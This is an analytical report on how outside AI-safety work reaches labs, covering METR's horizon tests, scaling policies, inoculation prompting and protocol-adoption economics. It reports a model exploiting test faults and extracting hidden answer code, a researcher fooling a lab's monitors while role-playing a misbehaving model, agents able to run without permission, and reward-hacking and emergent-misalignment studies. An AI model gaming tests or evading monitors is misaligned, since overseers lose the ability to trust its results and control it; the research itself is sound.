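To measure a model's horizon well, METR needs tasks that the model often fails. Most of the tasks behind its original figures took people eight hours or less. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for December to February reported that models had nearly exhausted even an expanded set. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the example of Claude Opus 4.6, which had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that METR has few very long tasks and has often had to guess how long people would need for them.

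In *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, foxphilip points out that longer tasks are also more expensive to build and check. METR can time many people on a ten-minute task in an afternoon, but a single attempt at a two-week task takes two weeks of an expert's time.

Cheating makes the problem worse. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it caught the model exploiting faults in the tests more often than any other public model it had run on the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated the horizon in three ways:

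| How METR counts detected cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR did not regard any of these figures as a robust measurement. In the full title of METR's update that November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America (2026) reports in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* that the update includes much longer tasks and some that require judgement. In one task, models had to design new evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the results useful.

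OpenAI and Google have begun to publish task horizons based on work inside their own companies. This is the first level of uptake, since they have copied METR's idea but supply the tasks themselves. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) finds that, at an 80% success rate, extrapolations from METR's measure are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. This counts mainly against extending METR's trend to predict how long a research task AI can complete in a real workplace. It doesn't show that METR mismeasured its own tasks, but a lab that wants to know whether its models can replace its researchers has good reason to prefer its own data.

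### How much labs let METR see

METR's access has grown quickly. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), it received GPT-5 four weeks before OpenAI released the model in August 2025. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions, which made METR more confident that the test results weren't misleading. OpenAI then summarised METR's findings in the model's system card. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max later that year, METR estimated a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes and judged the model a low-risk improvement on GPT-5.

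By the time of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI was also giving METR the model's raw written reasoning and a version without the usual safeguards. But METR had signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. METR reported an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential information, and said the review had not changed any conclusions. Still, OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on private information, so METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

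Testing one model just before release also misses what a company does with its models internally. For its first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to the summary in METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for March to June, AI agents at these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start running without permission on a small scale, but could not have hidden a large operation from an active investigation. A METR researcher also spent weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving model. The researcher disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort, but the monitors would have caught the attempt almost at once if they had also been reading the researcher's notes, as they could read a model's reasoning.

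In October 2026, Anthropic went further and gave a METR team what Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people received company equipment and workspace. Anthropic reasoned that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, so it lets outsiders examine the evidence and publish their conclusions.

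The terms of review have also changed. Anthropic had the right to veto an earlier, lighter review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), though it did not remove anything. For the deeper *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. METR disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

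METR could share its main conclusions about risk. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models in mid-July had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated AI research. Readers can't check that judgement without the missing evidence. Even so, an outside group had seen the private evidence and publicly questioned a lab's reading of its own threshold, which it could not have done with only a score from an open test.

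### A template for when to stop

METR called its template a responsible scaling policy (RSP), where "scaling" means making AI systems more capable. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) lists five parts that a good policy should have:

- limits, meaning the dangerous capabilities that the lab's current safeguards could not handle
- the protections needed to contain the risks
- evaluations that would give early warning of those capabilities
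- a response, including a pause if the lab can't improve its protections quickly enough
- accountability, so that outsiders can check and criticise what the lab does

METR illustrated the idea with a model that could talk an untrained person through making a biological weapon. The lab would need to stop all users, including its own staff, from getting that help, and to prevent anyone from stealing the model. If it couldn't control what users did, it would have to refrain from deploying the model, even internally. If it couldn't prevent theft, it would have to secure the model as well as possible and stop developing others with the same ability until its security improved. For some capabilities, such as automating AI research, METR thought the pause might have to last indefinitely.

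METR thought careful labs might slow down while careless ones raced ahead, so it suggested an exception. A lab could continue scaling if it believed its rivals' work posed unacceptable risks and it had exhausted the alternatives, including intensive lobbying for regulation. But it would have to tell its employees, its board and the government that it was using the exception and that its scaling was no longer safe.

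METR's template laid out the overall procedure and included sample wording, but METR could not supply the most important part, a test or score that a lab could use as it stood. METR admitted that the science was very new and that nobody could be sure of building tests that would catch real dangers without constant false alarms.

### Who wrote it first

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023, a week before METR's page appeared on 26 September, but METR wrote then that it had already been consulting several parties about such policies. *Responsible Scaling Policies* (elifland, 2023), a LessWrong entry from that October, credits ARC Evals with the proposal and Anthropic with putting a version of it into practice.

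The public documents suggest that the scaling policy approach was developed jointly. The general idea came largely from Christiano and ARC Evals, and Anthropic wrote the first full company policy. The documents don't show what Anthropic would have written by itself. Anthropic was also unusually receptive, since it wanted other labs to adopt such policies. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic welcomed the British government's support for the approach and called its commitment to pause perhaps the policy's most notable feature.

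### From one lab to twenty

METR predicted that more than one developer would adopt a reasonably strong policy within a few months. OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Both frameworks tied safeguards to levels of dangerous capability, as METR had proposed, but each company wrote its own text.

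Later that May, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish frameworks that set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. The signatories included Meta and xAI, which had not yet published such policies. Longterm Wiki's *Responsible Scaling Policies*, a machine-compiled page, counts 20 companies with published frameworks by December 2025.

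Governments also helped get companies to write these policies. The British technology secretary was already discussing responsible scaling before METR published its template, and the summit put companies under pressure to sign something in public. So it is hard to know how many would have written a policy just because METR had shown them how. Some of the same ideas have since entered legislation. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes company frameworks as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

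The frameworks vary in how much they commit a company to do. Longterm Wiki reports that SaferAI, a group that rates them, gave the major ones 1.9 to 2.2 out of 5 for specificity. A vague threshold weakens a promise to halt, because the company itself decides whether it has reached the threshold.

### What happened to the promise to halt

Anthropic's policy is the best place to look for dilution, since it is the oldest and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes a log of every revision. Its main terms changed as follows:

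| | September 2023 | October 2024 to May 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt | Pause training if safeguards fall behind | Do not train or deploy without adequate safeguards | Delay only in specified competitive situations |
| Evidence | Tests chosen in advance | A case that the model is far enough from each threshold | A strong argument that risk is low, as a recommendation for the whole industry |
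| Ability to copy itself and survive independently | Triggers stricter safeguards | Triggers more testing | Not a separate threshold |
| Interval for full assessments | Three months | Six months | Three to six months, for a broader Risk Report |

Much of the early softening concerned tests. In October 2024, Anthropic dropped its requirement for a sixfold margin between current models and a dangerous threshold because it did not think the science could support such a precise figure. It also stopped treating autonomous replication, a model's ability to acquire resources and copy itself, as an automatic trigger for stricter safeguards, because it had come to think the level it originally chose was not dangerous enough to need them. ARC Evals had specialised in testing for this ability, and METR had used it as one of the template's two main examples.

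Some of these changes were sensible, because a lab that must run an outdated test every three months has less time to devise a better one. But the changes also gave Anthropic more freedom to decide what the evidence meant.

The revision of 14 May 2025 is harder to defend. Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard sets out how well the company must protect its more dangerous models from theft. The revision removed sophisticated insiders from the attackers those protections had to withstand. Eight days later, Anthropic applied ASL-3 for the first time, to Claude Opus 4. It explained the change by saying that few employees could steal a model and that the main danger came from large numbers of people misusing one. That may be right, but narrowing the requirement just before having to meet it invites suspicion.

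On 24 February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and most of the stronger safety standards are now in the industry list. Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model, roughly one that can automate AI research, in either of two situations:

- Anthropic has a clear lead, and it can't yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.
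- Every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument, and Anthropic's own safeguards are weaker than theirs.

Neither covers a close race against a careless rival, which is when a lab would be under the most pressure to cut corners. Anthropic added in April that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too, but it does not have to.

OpenAI had moved in a similar direction. The April 2025 revision of its policy still required adequate safeguards before it released a model with "High" capabilities, but allowed it to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable protections. OpenAI promised to announce any such change and to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. METR still used this version when it assessed GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026.

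### Anthropic's reasons and the replies

Anthropic defends the rewrite as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that if it paused while others continued, developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. It acknowledges that this situation has not yet arisen but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

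Critics thought Anthropic had broken a promise. PC Gamer quoted the original policy, which Anthropic had said "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if its safety procedures fell behind. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi writes that many close observers thought Anthropic had gone back on its commitments, and that some concluded no lab's safety promises were worth much. thezvi also asks why anyone else should make such a commitment if Anthropic can't.

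In its 2023 template, METR also thought that a lab might sometimes have to continue because its rivals would, so Anthropic's reasoning fits the original idea. But METR made stopping the rule and continuing an exception, which a lab could use only by admitting that its work was unsafe. Anthropic has made continuing the default, though it kept some of the openness by promising to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms. If it relies heavily on the argument that rivals are just as dangerous, it must also report its lobbying for regulation and get approval from its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body with power over the company.

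The older promise was also meant to reassure competitors. METR hoped that adopting an RSP would be a strong and reliable signal of how a lab would behave. That signal is much weaker if the lab can rewrite its commitment before it ever requires the lab to stop, even if the lab has good reasons for the change.

Anthropic's policy requires outside review only when a model crosses the automated research threshold and the company redacts so much that the public can't judge its conclusions, or when its Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one. Anthropic has invited METR to review its work without waiting for either condition, but it could easily withdraw this voluntary access.

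### Why the policies outran the tests

A company can write a scaling policy in a few weeks, and the policy requires little of the company until a model approaches a threshold. METR designed RSPs to appeal both to people who feared catastrophe and to people who thought it too early to worry. This helped adoption, because a sceptical company could sign believing that it would never have to stop. The Seoul signatories gave up almost nothing on the day they signed, whereas a website that honours Global Privacy Control loses advertising data immediately.

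Tests are expensive to create, and they become less useful as models improve. Between o3 and Claude Mythos Preview, the longest time horizon METR measured rose from under two hours to more than 17, and the tasks that had worked for o3 could barely measure Mythos Preview. The policies also require evidence that is harder to collect than a time horizon. METR ran a randomised trial of how much AI speeds up programmers, but its follow-up became unreliable, partly because some developers would no longer do certain work without AI.

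Even a numerical threshold can be difficult to apply. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research includes a doubling of the rate of AI progress. If computing power and better algorithms normally make training nine times more effective each year, doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one, so training becomes 9 × 9 = 81 times more effective. Someone must decide whether AI caused the increase or the company just hired more people and bought more chips. Anthropic revised this threshold in April and again in July 2026, and conceded that it had "proven difficult to operationalize".

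METR ran into the same difficulty with GPT-5.6 Sol, for which its own test gave results anywhere from 11 hours to more than 270. It relied instead on the general trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied. METR concluded that the model had not reached the "Critical" threshold in OpenAI's framework, which is for models that can improve AI themselves.

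## Training methods from outside the labs

METR's tests and policy template help a lab decide what to do with a model, but a lab also needs ways to train one that behaves well. The last of the three AI cases, a training method called inoculation prompting, comes close to Christiano's hope that labs would immediately adopt a method from outside. Two groups of researchers published it in October 2025, and by the following February Anthropic was using it to train its most capable model.

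Training methods are harder to trace than the other designs. Anyone can look up which authority issued a website's certificate, but outsiders usually learn which training methods a lab uses only if the lab tells them. Anthropic has disclosed that it uses this method, and other labs may use it without having announced it.

### Telling a model to cheat so that it doesn't learn to

Labs train models partly on examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning) and partly by rewarding answers that score well (reinforcement learning). Both can teach bad habits. For example, a model rewarded whenever its code passes a test may learn to pass the test without solving the problem. Exploiting a flaw in a task this way is called reward hacking. Better tests would help, but they are expensive, and someone has to think of every loophole. Another method, inoculation prompting, keeps the flawed examples but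 changes the instructions that come with them.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tried this on short programming problems in *Inoculation Prompting*. For example, a problem might ask for a function that returns the first item of each list it receives, and include one test that expects `[1, 3]` for the input `[[1, 2], [3]]`.

1. The answer in the training data cheats by returning the expected result whatever the input:

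```
def Extract(lst):
    return [1, 3]
```

2. In ordinary training, the model sees the problem followed by this answer, and it learns to cheat in the same way on other problems.
3. With inoculation, the researchers add a sentence to the problem, telling the model that its code "should only work on the provided test case" and fail on everything else. They leave the answer alone. It now does exactly what the problem asked for.
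4. After training, the researchers remove the sentence. The model is now much more likely to write a function that works on any input:

```
def Extract(lst):
    return [item[0] for item in lst]
```

The usual explanation is that training changes a model most when an example differs from what the model would have done anyway. If the added sentence already makes the model cheat, it has little left to learn from an answer that cheats. To test this, Wichers and colleagues measured how strongly each candidate sentence made a model misbehave before training, and compared that with how well the sentence later worked as an inoculation. In four of five cases the correlation was between 0.57 and 0.90. The fifth model had never learned to follow instructions, so none of the sentences made it cheat, yet some of them still worked, which the explanation doesn't account for very well.

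Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) ran a neater test in a separate paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting*. They first taught a model that someone called Bob answers in Spanish. Then they trained it on answers written in all-caps Spanish, with the instruction "You are Bob." The model picked up the capitals but much less of the Spanish. The same instruction had no such effect on a model that had not been taught about Bob. A parallel experiment with Alice, who wrote in capitals, gave a weaker result.

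### What the first experiments found

Tan and colleagues' main concern was emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to misbehave more widely. A model trained to write insecure code, for example, may begin to express hostility to humans. The group trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on three datasets known to cause this, one of which contained only unusual tastes in art and music. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples prevented most of the wider misbehaviour with all three datasets. The models still learned the narrow behaviour, such as writing insecure code.

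Wichers and colleagues focused on whether a model can still learn something useful from bad data. Besides the programming problems, they tested restaurant reviews with a misleading pattern, maths problems that taught the model to agree with the user, and persuasive but abusive Reddit replies. Inoculation reduced the unwanted behaviour in all four settings with little loss of ability. With two of the four inoculation sentences they tried on the programming problems, the model solved more problems after training than before, even though every training example contained a solution that cheated.

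The method can be sensitive to wording. In the maths experiment, replacing "Behave as if" with "Respond as if" removed much of the benefit. Researchers also need to know what bad behaviour to expect. One of the researchers reported, in the discussion under the two groups' joint announcement, *Inoculation prompting*, that a general instruction to get reward by any means worked less well than a specific one. The groups also got conflicting results on data that mixes good and bad examples, which is what labs mostly have. Tan's group found that an instruction worked poorly if it described only half the data, while Wichers's group found that it worked well on an even mix of cheating and correct code.

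Later work has been less encouraging. *How hard is it to inoculate against misalignment generalization?* (2026), by a co-author of one of the original papers, describes a dataset of more realistic reward hacks. None of the prompts the author tried on it cleanly reduced the misalignment.

### A version that users can't undo

The main weakness of inoculation is that it hides a behaviour behind an instruction, and the behaviour can return when someone gives that instruction. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-4.1 models inoculated with the "malicious, evil assistant" prompt still misbehaved under some harmless system prompts. Tan, an inventor of the method, was a co-author.

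*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) measured how easily a user could bring the misaligned behaviour back. The researchers trained a Qwen model on reckless advice about extreme sports, using a recent variant of inoculation that mixes in clean examples. When a user typed the inoculation prompt or something close to it, 32% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned.

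Their remedy is to inoculate with a word that nobody can type:

1. They add a made-up word to the model's vocabulary and teach the model what it means, using about a thousand pairs of answers with and without the bad behaviour. Nothing else in the model changes at this stage.
2. They train the model on the bad examples, with the new word in place of the English instruction.
3. They delete the word before release. The model breaks anything a user types into its ordinary vocabulary, so no typed text can produce the missing word.

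In the sports experiment, this cut the misaligned answers from 32% to 0.1%. Africa and Holmes also repeated the programming experiment on three models and counted how often each one cheated on new problems:

| Model | After ordinary training | After inoculation in English | After inoculation in English, if a user types the instruction | After inoculation with the new word, if a user types the instruction |
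|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 96.3% | 4.9% | 75.6% | 29.7% |
| Gemma | 98.5% | 5.3% | 80.1% | 73.7% |
| OLMo | 87.1% | 5.7% | 80.9% | 10.4% |

Qwen's 29.7% is close to the rate at which it cheated on request before any of this training. Gemma already cheated almost every time someone asked, so there was little room for the new word to help.

The new word did not help with flattery or harassment, and on OLMo it sometimes made the model lose useful behaviour. Another new method, gradient routing, sends what a model learns from bad examples into separate parameters and deletes them before release. It usually left less of the bad behaviour in the model, but it could also remove good behaviour. In the sports experiment on Gemma, researchers wanted the model to keep giving historical background, which it did in 13% of answers after gradient routing and 89% after inoculation with the new word.

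### How Anthropic uses it

Both October papers studied only supervised fine-tuning. In November 2025, Anthropic applied inoculation to reinforcement learning in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues. The study examined the risk that a model that learns to cheat on training tasks will also behave badly elsewhere. Anthropic later described the study's model as generally prone to misbehave, without a consistent goal of its own.

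Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* of February 2026, on Claude Opus 4.6, states that the company uses that study's method in its "highest-risk settings". These settings probably include some maths tasks, because a footnote mentions maths tasks with inoculation prompts. Anthropic had asked an earlier Claude model to rate every training task on whether it might encourage power-seeking, and these maths tasks scored highest, though only 18 out of 100. Their instruction to misbehave evidently looked suspicious to the reviewing model.

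Two months later, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on Claude Mythos Preview, called inoculation a "backup mitigation". Anthropic first checks training tasks for flaws and then monitors what the model does during training. It acknowledges that the checks missed some faulty tasks. Inoculation could help with those, but only if the prompt covers the kind of cheating they allow. Staff who overlooked a flaw may not have written a prompt for it.

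This is level two of uptake, use of the method itself, within about four months of publication. How much the method helps is less clear. Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 showed no significant increase in reward hacking over earlier models despite far more reinforcement learning, except on some tasks that involve operating a computer through its screen. But Anthropic had taken many measures against reward hacking at once, so this result doesn't show how much inoculation contributed. Africa and Holmes note that in other researchers' experiments, inoculation gave only partial protection against reward hacking in reinforcement learning.

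### Who was outside?

Whether this counts as outsiders changing a lab's practice depends on who the outsiders were.

| | Authors | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Wichers and colleagues | Two Anthropic Fellows, five from MATS, one each from Constellation and Redwood Research, two from Anthropic | Anthropic Fellows Program |
| Tan and colleagues | Six from the Center on Long-Term Risk, two of them also at universities, and one from AISI | Grants from Open Philanthropy, Foresight and the Cooperative AI Foundation |

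Most of Wichers and colleagues' group did not work for Anthropic, but the project was part of Anthropic's fellowship programme, two Anthropic researchers were co-authors, and the company published the results on its blog. Calling the project outside pressure would be misleading. Anthropic's February report links to this work when it mentions inoculation prompting.

Tan and colleagues were independent, doing their research at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a nonprofit, with money from foundations. They came up with the name "inoculation prompting". But they thanked Samuel Marks, one of the Anthropic authors on the other paper, for feedback, so the two groups were in contact by the time they published. According to the joint announcement, the groups discovered the overlap too late to merge the projects and agreed to share a name and a release date.

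Anthropic would therefore very probably have had the method without Tan's group. A third group, led by Ariana Azarbal, was working on a similar method for reinforcement learning at the same time. An earlier clue came from the researchers who discovered emergent misalignment, who had noticed that training on insecure code did not cause it when the user asked for the code for teaching purposes. Because several groups were converging on the same idea, the absence of any one of them would probably have delayed the field by a few months at most.

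Tan's group, a separate team, made the method easier to trust by finding the same effect on other models and problems. Independent researchers have since done much of the work to find where it fails. Their work could influence how Anthropic uses the method, but neither it nor Tan's result shows that outsiders caused Anthropic to adopt it.

### Filtering and circuit breakers

A developer may prefer that a model never learn some dangerous knowledge, such as how to make a weapon. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues at EleutherAI, AISI and elsewhere removed dangerous material from the huge body of text a model learns from first. They concluded that this protects models against tampering even when anyone can download them. Such models are hard to protect because people who have a model's parameters can remove safeguards that its developer added late in training.

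Anthropic also filters training data, using the tools that monitor its models during reinforcement learning to screen examples for supervised fine-tuning. But this filtering targets bad behaviour rather than dangerous knowledge, so it isn't evidence that *Deep Ignorance* had any influence. Such evidence would be hard to find, because labs already choose which text to train on and could easily have thought of leaving out dangerous material on their own.

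Circuit breakers, a method from 2024, interrupt states inside the model that lead to harmful answers. A lab that wanted to use them would have to make sure they did not also interrupt harmless work.

These methods require very different amounts of effort from a lab. Filtering has to happen before the longest and most expensive stage of training, so a lab can't try it on a model it already has. Inoculation requires only one extra sentence in a set of training examples, and a lab can test it on a small model and drop it if it fails. Outsiders could also demonstrate inoculation cheaply and without special access to a leading company's model. Tan's group showed the effect on GPT-4.1 using a training service that OpenAI sells to its customers.

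### Papers, code and people

Inoculation prompting hardly needed a reference implementation. Wichers and colleagues released their code, but an engineer at a lab could apply the idea after reading the first page of the paper. A reference implementation mattered much more for the Signal Protocol, because it is difficult to write good cryptography from a description. Code should also matter more for Africa and Holmes's version of inoculation prompting, which involves several kinds of training questions and settings that they chose by trial and error.

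People also carry methods into labs, along with practical knowledge that a paper leaves out. Alex Cloud co-wrote both Azarbal's paper and Anthropic's November study. Fellowships make such overlaps common because a fellow can work with lab staff on a problem the lab already has, so the lab doesn't need persuading that the work is relevant. But a lab that runs a fellowship can steer what its fellows study, and a method that would slow the company down may never become a project.

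People who worked inside labs, including Christiano, did much to develop training on human feedback, the most successful alignment method so far. Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote *Deep Ignorance*, also played an important early part in that work at OpenAI and DeepMind, according to Resolution, the nonprofit he later co-founded.

### OpenAI's grant and Resolution's plans

OpenAI has committed $7.5 million to The Alignment Project, a fund AISI created for independent research, which is about a fifth of the fund's total of more than £27 million. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* justifies the funding by arguing that labs are best placed to do work that needs the most advanced models and a lot of computing power, while independent researchers can explore theory and unusual ideas that don't fit a company's plans. OpenAI particularly wants research that would still be useful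 if today's main methods stop working as models improve.

These are sensible reasons to fund ideas, and OpenAI says it has no influence over which projects get the money. But most of those ideas will be far from ready for a lab to use, and the grant doesn't commit OpenAI to using the results. It also leaves independent researchers without much of the access they would need to show that a method works on a frontier model.

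Resolution, which launched as Sequent, wants to close that gap by being large. It brings together researchers from AISI's alignment team and Timaeus, a nonprofit that studies how neural networks learn. It hopes to have 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years. It also hopes to raise $100 million to $150 million at first, then at least ten times as much if its early work goes well. Much of the money would pay for AI systems to do research. Its founders concede that no nonprofit working on alignment theory has yet changed how labs train their largest models.

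Resolution also expects its size to help it get access to labs' best models. Labs may refuse to share these with outsiders who can't protect them from theft, and one large organisation can afford better security than many small ones. Resolution plans to publish openly and quickly, after checking for results that could be misused, and to work with labs where their interests align. It has stayed outside the labs partly because "We might need to yell" if alignment turns out to be harder than labs admit, and partly because it thinks safety research inside labs has narrowed to too few approaches.

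Resolution's plan explains how it will do the research in more detail than how it will get anyone to use it. Christiano's plan for ARC covered adoption more fully. Resolution seems to rely mainly on the quality of its results and its founders' reputations. That may be enough for a method as easy to adopt as inoculation, but it is much less likely to work for one that requires a lab to slow down or give up some of a model's abilities.

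Africa and Holmes's new word could be an early test of whether outside groups can change lab practice. Africa works at Resolution and Holmes at AISI, and they propose a specific fix for a method that Anthropic already uses. Their paper came out in November 2026, so labs have had little time to respond. If a lab adopts the word, outsiders will have a much stronger claim to the credit than they have for the original method.

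## What separated the designs that spread from those that stalled or were weakened

Anthropic was using inoculation prompting within about four months of its publication, while Do Not Track failed despite the backing of every major browser. Such differences are easy to explain in hindsight. Two accounts of why people adopt new internet technology are a useful check because they predate most of the eight designs.

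### Two earlier accounts of adoption

Thaler and Aboba (2008), in *What Makes for a Successful Protocol?* (RFC 5218), studied eight cases, from the web to Wi-Fi encryption. They called a protocol successful if it met its original goals and many people deployed it. Two conditions mattered most at the start. The protocol had to meet a real need, so that each organisation that had to change something gained more than it lost. It also had to reward early adopters even if the rest of the internet did not support it.

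Free code and an open specification came next, and mattered mainly when rival proposals were otherwise about equally attractive. IPv4, the protocol the internet was built on, beat IPX, a rival that was arguably better designed, and many people credit IPv4's free code. Technical quality made little difference at first. WEP, an early form of Wi-Fi encryption, spread widely despite serious flaws because there was no alternative and each network could turn it on independently.

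Ozment and Schechter (2006), in *Bootstrapping the Adoption of Internet Security Protocols*, asked why people fail to adopt a security technology that would leave them all better off. In their model, x is the share of users who have adopted it, B(x) is the benefit to each adopter, and c is the cost of adopting. People adopt when B(x) is greater than c. The benefit rises quickly at first and then more slowly, up to a maximum, M, when everyone has joined:

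```
B(x) = ln(1 + Q × x)
Q    = e^M − 1
```

Suppose M is 4 and c is 2, in units of $100:

| Share of users who have adopted | Benefit to each adopter | Benefit minus the $200 cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $43 | −$157 |
| 5% | $130 | −$70 |
| 12% | $201 | $1 |
| 30% | $284 | $84 |
| 100% | $400 | $200 |

Each user would be $200 better off if everyone adopted, but the first few would lose most of what they spent. Adoption sustains itself only once about 12% of users have joined. Ozment and Schechter call this threshold the tipping point, and *Towards the Adoption of Anti-spoofing Protocols* (2017) calls the number of adopters needed to reach it "critical mass". Adoption can be slow. Engineers standardised IPv6, the successor to IPv4, in 1998, but *From TCP/IP to MCP* (2026) reports that it still serves only around half of internet users, because its incompatibility with IPv4 makes early adoption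 expensive.

A free reference implementation works like a subsidy in this model because it lowers the cost, c. If it halved the cost to $100, the tipping point would fall from 12% to about 3%, but the very first adopters would still lose money.

The problem is worse for technology that proves who sent a message. If Bob rejects unsigned email, he loses genuine messages from people who don't yet sign theirs, but if he accepts it, he gets little protection from forgeries. Suppose rejecting unsigned email costs him $100 when nobody else signs, and proportionately less as others begin to. With the original $200 cost, the tipping point then rises to about 27%.

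Ozment and Schechter list six remedies. A government can require everyone to adopt a technology, or only enough users to pass the tipping point. Designers can bundle it with something else people want, or make it useful within a single organisation. A group can agree to adopt it together, or someone can subsidise it. Clayton (2013), in *Overview of Economic Models*, gives later examples of subsidy and coordination. The registry for Sweden's .se domains charged less for those with DNSSEC, which adds digital signatures to the internet's directory of names, and adoption jumped overnight. Coordination brought an anti-forgery standard called DMARC to 70% of email accounts almost as fast.

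Ozment and Schechter also predicted that a partial US government mandate, bundled technologies and subsidised software would be enough for widespread adoption of DNSSEC, though they did not know how quickly. Nearly twenty years later, only 7% of domains were properly signed, and the rate at which signatures were checked was 36%, according to APNIC's *Towards an industry best practice for DNSSEC automation* (2026). Browsers never supported DANE, one of the bundled technologies, and it could do little to attract people to DNSSEC while it lacked adopters itself. Internet Society's *Where Did DNSSEC Go Wrong?* adds that the designers had expected individual administrators to recognise the benefits and act on them.

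### The eight cases side by side

In the table, level 1 means others copied the idea, level 2 means they used the code or method, level 3 means it was on by default, and level 4 means a rule required it. Do Not Track and Global Privacy Control (GPC) belong to one case but have separate rows because their outcomes differed.

| Design | Outcome | Level | Who paid to build it; to use it | Who gained | Could one party adopt alone? | Who decided | What adopters dropped |
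|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal Protocol | Spread, diluted | 3 in WhatsApp and Messenger | Donors and licensees; messaging companies | Users, and companies that wanted their trust | Yes, if it ran the whole service | WhatsApp and Facebook | Protection of metadata and backups |
| Let's Encrypt | Spread | 2, or 3 at many hosts | Sponsors; site owners, very little | Site owners and visitors | Yes | Site owners and hosting companies | Little |
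| Do Not Track | Stalled | 2 in browsers, almost none among advertisers | Researchers and browser makers; advertisers | Web users | No | Advertisers | Almost everything |
| GPC | Spread in part | 4 in some US states | Academics and partners; websites and advertisers | Web users | No | State officials | The opt-out, on about half of the sites checked |
| DP-3T | Spread, diluted | 1 | Universities; Apple, Google and health authorities | The public | No | Apple and Google | Open code and public control |
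| Divvi Up | Stalled | 2 | Grants and ISRG's donors; Mozilla | Mostly software users | Yes, with ISRG's help | Mozilla | Little |
| Inspect | Spread among outside testers | 2 | British government; testers | Testers | Yes | Apollo, METR and others | Little, but labs choose the tests |
| METR's tests and policy template | Policies spread, diluted | 1 | METR; labs | The public, and labs' reputations | Yes, at a competitive cost | Labs, under government pressure | The firm promise to halt |
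| Inoculation prompting | In use at one lab | 2 | Anthropic and foundations; Anthropic | Anthropic and its users | Yes | Anthropic | Nothing known |

### A reason to adopt, without waiting for others

Let's Encrypt is the best evidence that adopters need to gain something themselves, because it gave site owners a free certificate and their visitors no longer saw a warning. GPC is the strongest counterexample. A website that obeys the signal gives up advertising data, yet nearly half of the sites that researchers could check recorded the opt-out.

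The explanation is more useful if "benefit" covers only what the design itself does for the adopter. Ozment and Schechter also count avoiding a fine as a benefit, but if any reason for adopting counts, the explanation fits every possible outcome and can't be used to predict which designs will spread. Under the narrower definition, GPC is an exception.

The size of the benefit also seems to matter less than who receives it. Do Not Track could have helped far more people than Inspect ever will, but the gains would have gone to web users and the costs to advertisers. Thaler and Aboba observed that success comes most easily when the people who must deploy something also gain the most from it.

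Let's Encrypt also gives the strongest support to the second explanation, that designs spread when adopters do not have to wait for one another. Its certificates worked with existing browsers from the start, whereas DANE needed new browsers. WhatsApp fits this explanation even though encryption requires both people's phones to support it, because WhatsApp controlled the software on both and could upgrade its whole network by itself. Ozment and Schechter explain the success of SSH, a tool for securely controlling a remote computer, in a similar way. Organisations used it mostly on their own machines, so they got nearly the full benefit without anyone else's cooperation.

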